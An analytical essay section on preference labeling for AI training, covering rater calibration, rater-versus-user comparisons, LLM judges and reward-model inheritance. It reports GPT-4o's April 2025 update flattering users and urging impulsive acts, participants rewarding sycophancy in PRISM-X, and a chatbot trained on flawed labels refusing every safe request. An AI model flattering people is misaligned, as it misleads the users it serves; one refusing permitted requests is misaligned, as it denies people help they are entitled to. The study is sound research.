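The practice-only group matters because McCusker and Hauenstein's results suggest that training works partly through practice. If the company compared trained raters with people who had neither trained nor practiced, it might credit the author's rulings with an improvement that came from judging 20 more pairs.

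The main score for each choice is the share of users who made the same choice. A rater who picks the direct response about the wall scores 60%, and one who picks the cautious response scores 40%. The company should average these scores separately for factual pairs and value pairs. If the full session raises the average for factual pairs, calibration is removing misreadings. If it lowers the average for value pairs and discussion alone doesn't, the rulings are causing guideline capture. If both happen in the same trial, the company should keep the factual rulings and reconsider the others.

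This score rewards exaggeration. If every rater chose the direct response about the wall, the match would rise from 52% to 60%, even though the labels would no longer reflect the 40% of users who disagree. The company should therefore also report the share of raters who chose the response the guideline favors, minus the share of users who did. For the wall, this gap would be 45 points after calibration in the example, and −40 points if every rater chose the direct response.

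Five raters in the same discussion may all have followed one persuasive colleague, so the analysis should compare group averages and include everyone who started. If group averages typically vary by 5 points, six groups of each kind give about an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference, the size of the drop in the match with tenants in the wall example. One 30-rater session of each kind would use the same number of raters but produce only one average per kind, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the rulings from the effect of whoever spoke first.

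The judgments from two months later may differ from the early ones, because raters can lose the habit of checking dates but still see a clause in the amended guideline every day. If the match on factual pairs has slipped back but the shift on value pairs has lasted, the raters need more practice at spotting errors, and the company should have users review the clause.

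## Testing whether trained raters match users

Calibration can make raters agree more with one another but less with users. A company that wants its labels to represent users therefore has to decide which of the users' judgments the labels should reflect, then compare raters with users directly.

The tenant with the scuffed wall might pick the direct answer because it is short and supports her position. One click can record this immediate choice. Suppose she then sends her landlord an angry letter, loses the argument and wishes the chatbot had told her to see a lawyer. Her considered judgment is what she would choose after seeing the relevant facts and arguments, and perhaps the consequences. The landlord has to deal with the letter although he never used the chatbot. If the company wants the views of everyone affected, as the argument from legitimacy requires, it can't survey only users.

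Researchers seldom specify which of these they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of alignment papers, found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", although 90% treated values as measurable. Of the papers that used human raters, 77% didn't state how many there were. Results are hard to interpret when a paper doesn't specify what raters are being compared with, because raters who favor the cautious answer could fail a test against tenants' immediate choices but pass one against their considered judgments.

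### OpenAI's survey of the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is the largest published comparison between a company's written standard and the public's choices. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by their own preference and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model write three of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

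OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec, which participants didn't read themselves. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

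Whether 80% is a good result depends on how often participants agreed with one another. Suppose OpenAI counted pairs of responses. If participants split 80 to 20 on every pair, two participants would agree 68% of the time, and a ranker that always sided with the majority would agree with people 80% of the time. The Spec would then match the public as well as any single standard could. If participants were unanimous on every pair, 80% would mean that the Spec's ranking contradicted every participant on one pair in five.

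No trained raters took part, so the survey can't show whether people working under OpenAI's rater guidelines choose as the public does. The survey is also limited as a test of the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. A useful control would have been for the same model to rank the responses without the Spec. If it had predicted people's choices equally well, we could conclude little about the Spec from the 80% figure.

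OpenAI also required participants to read English, and it chose the prompts. Different prompts could have produced a much higher or lower figure. OpenAI's researchers and models then turned the participants' rankings and comments into proposed changes. Internal reviewers weighed these against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant.

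A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind people's choices. The survey's participants had rated possible criteria for each answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, some of which conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

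The researchers used these criteria to score new responses to 140 of the prompts. They had 982 people rank the responses, including 685 who had taken part in the original survey and 297 who were new. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one for each prompt, the scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the combined ranking.

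Hitzig and colleagues show how often two participants chose the same winner only as a line on a chart, but their other results allow an estimate. If the scores match the majority's choice on 75% of pairs, and the majority contains a share m of the participants, the scores match an individual's choice 0.75m + 0.25(1 − m) of the time. If that rate is 61%, then m is 72%, and two participants would agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). The estimate is rough because it assumes the majority is the same size on every pair. It suggests that the crowd's written criteria predict one participant's choice about as well as another participant's choice does.

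The 80% and 60% figures are compatible because the two surveys used different material. The first used responses written to represent different opinions. In the second, two of the three responses were rewrites of the third, and people tend to split more evenly over similar responses.

### Raters compared with other people

OpenAI's InstructGPT project included an early test of whether raters' preferences hold beyond the people who supplied the training data. The researchers hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not been through the screening described earlier. This group ranked the models much as the training raters did, and its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the training raters.

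The researchers also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop of under three points suggests that the labels didn't depend heavily on which contractors did the work. But the held-out raters came from the same vendors and were also paid to judge prompts for OpenAI, so the result is better evidence about replacing one contractor with another than about replacing contractors with users.

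Studies of emotional support come closer to testing this, because they compare experts with ordinary people. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the two groups' ratings of chatbot replies on three scales, Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The comparisons involving experts cover 60 items.

| Agreement between | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay people | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
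| Average lay rating and average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The middle row is an intraclass correlation and the others are weighted kappas, so small differences between rows mean little. But individual lay people agreed poorly, while their average rating agreed moderately with the experts'. Much of the disagreement among lay people must therefore have been individual variation that averaging removes. Even after averaging, their ratings didn't fully match the experts' on Soothe and Reframe, so the two groups may also have had different standards.

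Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts gave 1,050 ratings each and crowdworkers gave 2,844, on 21 questions. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, and the crowdworkers were less reliable. Across the questions, crowdworkers' agreement with the experts correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' agreement with each other. A stronger correlation would be expected if crowdworkers had shared the experts' standard but applied it less carefully, though 21 questions are too few to measure the correlation well.

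Neither study shows that the experts were right about users. Kumar and colleagues asked, among other things, how far a reply would make the other person feel understood. An expert can have a good theory about that, but the person who received the reply knows whether they felt understood.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated the replies of up to four models, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. The dataset covers 8,011 conversations and includes samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. No trained raters judged the same replies, but a later experiment used the dataset to test a related question.

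In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained on its own preference data. They trained one copy further on the pooled PRISM ratings, and another so that it adapted to each participant's own ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 participants came back and talked to the models without knowing which was which. They chose the pooled model's opening reply as their favorite in 28.5% of trials and the starting model's in 22.0%. After longer conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale.

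Training on users' own ratings improved a model that Meta had already trained on preference data, but this doesn't show that Meta's labels had recorded somebody else's values. The retrained models wrote longer replies, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.6. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. Adapting the model to each individual added only 1.5 points beyond pooling, which suggests that the participants had similar tastes, at least in chatbot style.

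In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta's researchers found larger differences when they offered people responses that represented different values. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to each judge responses to 20 everyday prompts. Most prompts came with two responses leaning towards opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, plus a balanced one and a model's ordinary reply. The researchers used these value scales to score each person's choices and the responses that 21 language models wrote.

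The models' English responses aligned with only 41% of people's preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two main value scales, not a rate of agreement. The other 59% leaned further towards tradition, or towards economic and physical security, than any of the 21 models did. Raters' labels may have contributed to this, but so may the text the models learned from. The annotators trained for the project's dataset judged different sets of responses from those the public judged, so the two groups' choices can't be compared item by item.

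The study also suggests that a model's ordinary responses often vary too little in the values they express for such a comparison. When the researchers drew four ordinary responses from a model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained none that leaned towards tradition or security. If both responses in a pair are secular, a religious user and a secular rater may well prefer the same one, so a test made of such pairs would make raters appear to match users.

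### When user feedback is the wrong guide

If raters and users differ, correcting the raters to match users' clicks may be a mistake. OpenAI gave clicks more influence over ChatGPT in April 2025, with bad results.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

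Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the favorable A/B test results and the testers' vague unease. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

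In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a fair description of the problem, but the evidence doesn't isolate the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the cause, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. The company also presented its explanation as an early assessment.

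The episode is also a weaker case for relying on experts over users than it seems. The testers hadn't identified the fault, and OpenAI recognized it over the following weekend partly from users' feedback. Users who liked the model in a brief trial and users who complained after the launch gave evidence about different things, and they may not have been the same people.

PRISM-X offers more controlled evidence that people reward flattery. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model grade the sycophancy of every model's replies from 1 to 10. The two models trained on participants' ratings scored half a point higher on this scale than the models without that training. Among replies of equal length and similar in other respects, participants' ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. The corresponding increase for specific, tailored content was 4.9 points. Participants gave these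 ratings within a single session, so the study can't show whether they would have regretted their choices later.

Clicks and votes are also imperfect measures of what people want. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no obligation or incentive to answer consistently. A user in a hurry may click either response just to continue. The paper proposes using a statistical model of how users annotate to filter out low-quality annotations. Whoever sets such a filter again has some influence over whose preferences count.

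Public votes also depend on who saw an answer. For this reason, when Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit in *Too Good to Be Real?*, they compared votes only between answers to the same question. Even then, they described votes as signals of engagement rather than direct measurements of preference.

What people do can differ sharply from what they say they prefer. In PRISM-X, the model a participant addressed first, or wrote to most, matched the one they said they preferred only about 30% to 39% of the time. With four models to choose from, chance would give 25%. A company that inferred preference from either behavior would have picked a different model for most of these people. Ratings and the amount people said they would pay for a weekly subscription agreed more often, pointing to the same model 72% of the time.

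### Whether unstable answers are preferences

Users also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged some of the pairs again in a later session. They favored the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The percentages imply groups of 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

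Users' inconsistency limits how closely any rater can match them. If a user picks her usual favorite in each pair 80% of the time, she will repeat her own choice 68% of the time when shown the same pair twice. A rater who knew her favorite in every pair would still match only 80% of her answers. A company whose raters match users 75% of the time would therefore be wrong to blame the raters for all of the other 25%.

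Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the more radical conclusion that many of these answers may not reflect preferences at all. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. In one of their own examples, a PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and the model's routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

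They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30.

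The paper's most quoted result is that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the result doesn't show that people who kept changing their minds had corrupted the labels.

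Suppose a theme contains two mild prompts and three serious ones. A careful rater gives the mild ones 20 and the serious ones 80, and would do so again next month. If her ratings vary just as much across the whole dataset, she scores no better on this measure of consistency than someone rating at random. Another rater who gives all five prompts a 90, but varies more on other themes, gets a perfect score. A poor score can therefore mean either that a rater's answers are unstable or that the rater distinguishes between mild and serious cases.

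The reversals are also hard to interpret because some verdicts will change whenever a company changes its pool of annotators, especially with five votes per prompt. In simulations where five people judged each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues found that using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, while using only the less consistent half changed 11. Comparing these figures with the number of reversals from randomly chosen halves would show how many were related to consistency.

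The evidence is better that filtering makes the standard stricter. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. People with firm views on a theme may be stricter, or strict people may give similar scores to most prompts in a theme. Either way, a company that dropped the less consistent half would be leaving the decision to stricter people, and it should defend that as a choice about values. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

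Even a genuine change of answer on an identical item doesn't prove that the person has no preference. She may like the two responses almost equally, so that switching reflects real indifference. She may also have learned something between the two ratings, or had a different aim each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth recording. They classified 25 of 44 repeated PRISM ratings as showing no real preference, but they chose those 44 because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so we can't infer from the proportion how common such ratings are.

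Consistency doesn't prove that a preference exists. A bored rater who always picks the longer response will pass every repeat test. People can also be unsure about particular answers while holding steady general views. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That figure may be somewhat high, since people tend to agree with their own words and nearly half edited theirs when given the chance.

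Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project, which is cheap for a check on the whole pool. They also suggest using 15 to 20 repeats per rater to judge individuals, but this is too few. For a rater who truly repeats 68% of her choices, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

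### A protocol for comparing raters with users

None of these studies gave the same items to a company's working raters and to a sample of its own users. A company can run that comparison itself. For the deposit project, it could work like this:

1. Invite 400 people at random from everyone who asked the chatbot about renting in the past month. Sample people and not messages, or a few heavy users will dominate, and record how many decline.
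2. Assemble 200 pairs of responses. Take most of them from ordinary labeling work, and add some that differ clearly on something the guideline decides, such as whether to recommend a lawyer.
3. Mix the pairs into the normal work of 20 raters, each of whom judges all 200 under the guideline. Have each user judge 20 pairs, so that 40 users judge each one, and ask which response they would rather receive. Give users any facts they need, such as the legal deadline for returning a deposit.
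4. Use half of the users to sort the pairs. A pair is contested if at least 20% of them chose the less popular response. Measure agreement with the other half. If the same answers did both jobs, pairs that looked evenly split by chance would count as contested, and users would seem more divided than they are.
5. Two weeks later, show the raters 20 of the pairs again and each user four. Before users choose, give a random half of them a short argument for each response. The other half shows how often people change their answers anyway.

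At two minutes a judgment and $20 an hour, this costs about $9,300.

The analyst needs three agreement rates: between two users, between two raters, and between a rater and a user. They combine into a measure of how far apart the groups are:

gap² = (user–user agreement + rater–rater agreement) / 2 − rater–user agreement

In the scuffed-wall example, 60% of tenants but only 15% of calibrated raters chose the direct response, so two tenants would agree 52% of the time, two raters 74.5%, and a tenant and a rater 43%. The formula gives 0.2025, whose square root is 0.45, matching the 45-point difference between the groups. Averaging the rates over many response pairs before applying the formula gives the typical gap. Averaging the absolute differences between the two groups' percentages on each response pair would overstate the gap, because chance differences between small groups would count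 as real ones.

Suppose 150 of the pairs turn out to be uncontested and 50 contested, with these results:

| | Uncontested pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two users agree | 85% | 54% |
| Two raters agree | 88% | 74% |
| A rater and a user agree | 86% | 47% |
| Typical gap between raters and users | 7 points | 41 points |
| Typical gap between new and long-standing tenants | 0 points | 14 points |

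Over all 200 pairs, a rater and a user agree 76% of the time, and two users agree 77% of the time. On the contested pairs, raters match users less often than chance, but a company that reported only the totals could still claim that its raters represent users almost as well as users represent one another.

The last row helps to judge how serious that is. The typical gap between new and long-standing tenants is 14 points, much smaller than the 41-point gap between raters and tenants in general. The company should calculate a range for each gap by repeatedly redrawing the raters and users at random, since with only 20 raters, one or two unusual people could affect the result. If the gap remains clear, the randomized guideline test described earlier can show whether the guideline produced it or whether the people the company hires would have chosen differently from tenants anyway.

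The second round of judgments shows whether the gap remains after tenants reflect. Suppose 40% of tenants chose the cautious answer about the wall at first, and 70% chose it after reading an argument for each side, while the share hardly changed among those who read nothing. The raters would then be closer to what tenants want on reflection than to what tenants first chose. Before counting that in the raters' favor, the company should have tenants check that both arguments were fair, because the guideline author could easily write a stronger argument for the cautious side.

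## When an AI model applies the guidelines

Companies now give some of the rating work to language models that read the guideline directly, partly because models cost less than human raters. At two minutes a judgment and $20 an hour, a person's judgment costs about 67 cents. In a recent audit of AI essay grading, 110,571 calls to commercial models cost about $460, or less than half a cent each. Another reason, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, is that human labels can become outdated when a company changes its safety policy. A model can apply a new rule as soon as somebody has written it.

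### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the method and one of the problems that led to it. In one experiment, raters ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some raters favored responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. They argue that raters have to rely on their own biases when instructions aren't detailed enough.

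The method breaks a policy into true-or-false statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers set rules for which combinations are best. For example, when a request calls for refusal, the chatbot should ideally apologize briefly, say it can't help and not lecture the user. A simple formula turns the probabilities into a score, with weights chosen so that responses that better fit the rules score higher. OpenAI then adds this score to one from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness.

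The researchers labeled 518 responses themselves to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader gave the correct answer about 94% of the time, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%. A company that switches to a smaller, cheaper grader can therefore get much worse labels from the same guideline.

Mu and colleagues also trained a chatbot on safety labels from people who had worked under similar instructions for several months. It avoided disallowed content in every test response but answered only 85% of safe requests. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards scored 97% on both measures. OpenAI's researchers preferred that balance, though a company that cared only about avoiding disallowed content would have chosen the chatbot trained on human labels.

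The human labels initially did worse, producing a chatbot that refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal for raters to mark down, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing them was wrong. The instructions did not specify how many refusals to include. The researchers fixed the data by hand, and the 85% figure comes from the repaired version.

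Members of the research team who knew the policy well judged the final responses, so the comparison measures how closely each chatbot followed OpenAI's policy. The paper does not examine the design of that policy. A grader that applied the deposit project's lawyer rule perfectly would do well on the same kind of test, regardless of what tenants wanted.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic gives its models a much broader document to apply, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are preference labels, with Claude as the rater. The constitution also lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so Claude has had some part in writing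 the guideline it applies.

Mu and colleagues criticized an earlier Anthropic method because its principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, left the model to decide what counted as harmful. Narrow yes-or-no questions leave the model less discretion, but OpenAI concedes that they are hard to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay. Razeghi argues that somebody must decide how a general principle applies, and this is also true when the rater is an AI model.

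### Nine models rating hate speech

In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine language models the same ten questions about social media comments that people had answered for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They used the many-facet Rasch model to place the language models on a scale fitted to the human answers. All nine flagged content more readily than the median human rater. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (correlation 0.52), so a company that upgrades its rater may unintentionally loosen its standard.

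A scale built only from the nine models' answers ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Comparing the rankings alone would therefore not have revealed the difference.

Subtracting one number from each model's ratings wouldn't remove the difference either. The models were especially likely to rate a comment as hate speech overall, but generally less likely than expected to rate it as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol's examples suggest that the models interpreted the questions about severe content literally and the general question broadly. Severity also varied with the group targeted, as all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

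Reversing the questions, so that the one about genocide came first and the one about sentiment last, also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag content as hateful: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. These were the four least capable models on the index the researchers used. For GPT-OSS, the odds of giving the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%.

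The models also agreed with one another on questions whose answer scales didn't work. "Strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", but for dehumanization, violence and genocide the estimated thresholds were out of order. As a result, some of the five answers were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Agreement on the violence question was still 0.76 after correction for chance, because models that skip the same answers agree with one another. People had trouble with these scales too, and the analysis of their ratings reduced each of the three questions to two possible answers, so the questions themselves are probably part of the problem.

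### Twelve models grading essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. But every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a company that chose its rater by correlation would see little difference between the models.

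On four sets of English essays, the average scores from the harshest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those from two human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the models were still 8 to 15 times as spread out on a measure that allows for this. The human raters had trained for the exam, but nobody had calibrated the models to it. Rewording the rubric changed the models' ranking by harshness considerably in English but barely in Portuguese.

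Sunkavalli also looked for *halo*, where a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences its scores for separate qualities, such as grammar and argument. The planned analysis suggested that models showed more halo than trained people, but it compared models scoring Portuguese essays with people scoring English ones. When both scored the same English essays on the same qualities, no model showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters. Sunkavalli treats the question as open. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo, and any project that uses rubrics can easily take this precaution.

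The most important results for a labeling project concern version changes.

| Change of model | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

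All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient at one update and much harsher at the next, so a company can't predict the direction of a shift from past updates. Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change, but agreement changed too in four cases. It rose when the new model's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. The two Llama models were about equally far from the human average, on opposite sides. All the models ran on one hosting service, so its software may have caused some of the shifts.

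### One rater in place of many

Using a model as the rater removes two causes of drift, because a model doesn't get tired and a company can start a fresh conversation for every item so that earlier items don't affect later ones. But an update can shift all of a model's ratings at once, while human raters seldom all change on the same day. If one of 20 human raters becomes 10 percentage points more likely to choose cautious answers, the pool's average moves by half a point. If a single model does all the rating, an update with the same effect moves the average by 10 points.

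Asking the model many times doesn't protect against this. In the jury theorem, the accuracy gained by adding voters depends on independent judgments. If 101 copies of one model always give the same answer and that model is right 60% of the time, so is their majority. Some randomness in the answers helps very little. If repeated answers have a correlation of 0.9, ten calls are equivalent to about 1.10 independent ratings and 100 calls to about 1.11. In Sunkavalli's audit, repeated calls made scores steadier but didn't bring them up to human accuracy. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model's scores were further from one trained rater's scores than a second trained rater's were.

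A panel of different models is better than a single model, but its members can share a bias. A majority vote of Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models would still have flagged more than the median person did.

Disagreement among models is also not a reliable guide to which items need a person. In October 2026, Cong and colleagues compared eight people with 17 small open-weight models rating news summaries. The two groups' quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. As a sign of how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, the researchers measured how far its ratings fell from the Rasch model's predictions. On this measure, the rank correlation between people and models was only 0.09. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. A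 company that asked people to review only the items its models disagreed on would miss many that people disagree on.

### The author's wording and the model's habits

An AI rater gives the guideline author more influence. Under the full guideline in the earlier example, 90% of human raters chose the cautious answer about the scuffed wall, and the other 10% might have warned the company that the lawyer rule didn't fit such a simple question. A model might follow the rule every time, which would make agreement and gold-label scores perfect and remove the signs of guideline capture from the labels. The author's small decisions, such as the order of the questions, can also change the results.

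When the guidelines don't cover a case, the model's judgment depends on its training. OpenAI acknowledged this about the model that ranked responses for its public survey. The effect on judgments of style can be large. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports a Meta study in which AI judges preferred AI-written sections of research papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. An AI judge using a standard grading rubric scored the AI version higher every time, so writing down criteria didn't remove the preference. Some readers might share this preference, but a company can't assume they do.

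More detailed instructions help make a model's ratings more stable. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues gave seven models prompts that differed only in typos, line breaks or phrasing. On a set of conversations, a detailed rubric reduced the variation between prompts for all seven models, but none reached the researchers' threshold for a stable rater.

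### Checks before and after a change of model

A company should run these checks before replacing human raters with a model, and repeat them before moving to a new version.

1. *Choose the right people for comparison.* Collect human judgments on several hundred anchor items from whoever the labels are meant to represent. In the deposit project, that means lawyers for accuracy and tenants for directness. Keep some items out of the set used to tune the prompt.
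2. *Compare more than agreement.* Report the difference in average scores, the spread, and the results for each criterion and topic.
3. *Change things that shouldn't matter.* Swap the order of the two responses, reverse the questions and paraphrase the guideline. Labels that change are a measure of how much depends on presentation.
4. *Remove the guideline, then reverse it.* If the model chooses the cautious answer equally often with no guideline, the lawyer rule isn't deciding the label. If the model still usually chooses it when told to favor direct answers, its training is overriding the instructions.
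5. *Run the old and new versions side by side.* Do this while both are available, because providers withdraw models. One of Sunkavalli's 12 became unavailable partway through the study.

Suppose the two versions give the same label on 360 of 400 anchor pairs, which is 90% agreement. If 30 of the 40 changed labels moved towards the cautious answer and 10 moved away, z is 20 / √40, or about 3.2, so the new version is clearly more cautious despite the high agreement. Whether that is an improvement depends on what tenants chose for the same pairs.

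After the switch, the company should record the exact model version with every label and rerun the anchors on a schedule, even if the provider has announced no change. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays would usually have caught four of the five version shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

Labels from the old and new versions shouldn't go into the same training set without adjustment. Relabeling everything with the new version is often cheap enough, and it makes the labels consistent with one another, though not necessarily with what people want. Correcting the scores works less well. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct a harsh model's average. At a pass mark of 600, the model then wrongly failed 10% of all essays, down from 56%, but wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, so a project that uses a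 pass mark should keep people involved in decisions near it.

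## What a reward model inherits, and how to validate it

Training a reward model turns thousands of labels, from people or an AI rater, into one rule for scoring new responses. Some faults in the labels fade in the process, but the chatbot learns others.

### How faults in the labels reach the scores

Random error mostly weakens the signal. Suppose 80% of attentive raters would prefer response A, but a fifth of all labels are random clicks. Response A then wins only 74% of comparisons, and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.4 to 1.0, but A still scores higher. Carelessness does more damage when it is concentrated in one subject. If careless raters label most of the tenancy prompts, the reward model will score tenancy responses almost alike, and training will hardly improve the chatbot's answers on that subject.

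Random error can be a bigger problem in testing than in training. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 test responses and compared the same set of automated scores with scores from different pairs of human raters. The correlation between automated and human scores was 0.69 when the raters agreed poorly with each other and 0.86 when they agreed well. A reward model that reaches 80% accuracy on one dataset may therefore be no better than one that reaches 70% on another with noisier labels.

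Severity biases the scores if harsh and lenient raters see different systems or topics. In the earlier example, Alder and Birch were equally good, but Alder's pass rate was 12 points higher only because a lenient rater judged most of its responses. A reward model trained on those ratings would score Alder's way of writing about 0.56 logits higher, even without labels showing which system wrote each response. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM, where the responses come from 21 language models. The strongest predictor of how well the reward models handled a pair of responses was which models had written it. The reward models broadly favored the same language models that people did, so the study shows that a reward model can learn to favor a particular system's writing, but not that severity had distorted the scores.

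Drift causes a similar problem when each version of the chatbot is rated in a different month. In the earlier anchor example, raters' growing leniency explained about half of the 0.44-logit rise in pass rates between January and April. A reward model trained on both months would credit the whole rise to the April version's style, and the next round of training would push the chatbot further toward that style.

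Changes in who does the rating can also affect a reward model. On the Community Alignment dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the result could reflect their education or something else about that wave.

When every rater follows a guideline, the guideline becomes the training target. After the calibration session in the deposit project, 85% of raters chose the cautious answer about the scuffed wall, so the reward model scores it about 1.7 higher than the direct one. Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate this preference. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e raised to β times the gap in their rewards, where β sets how strongly training favours high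 scores. If the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time, it would end up giving the cautious answer 85% of the time with β at 1, and 99.5% of the time with β at 3.

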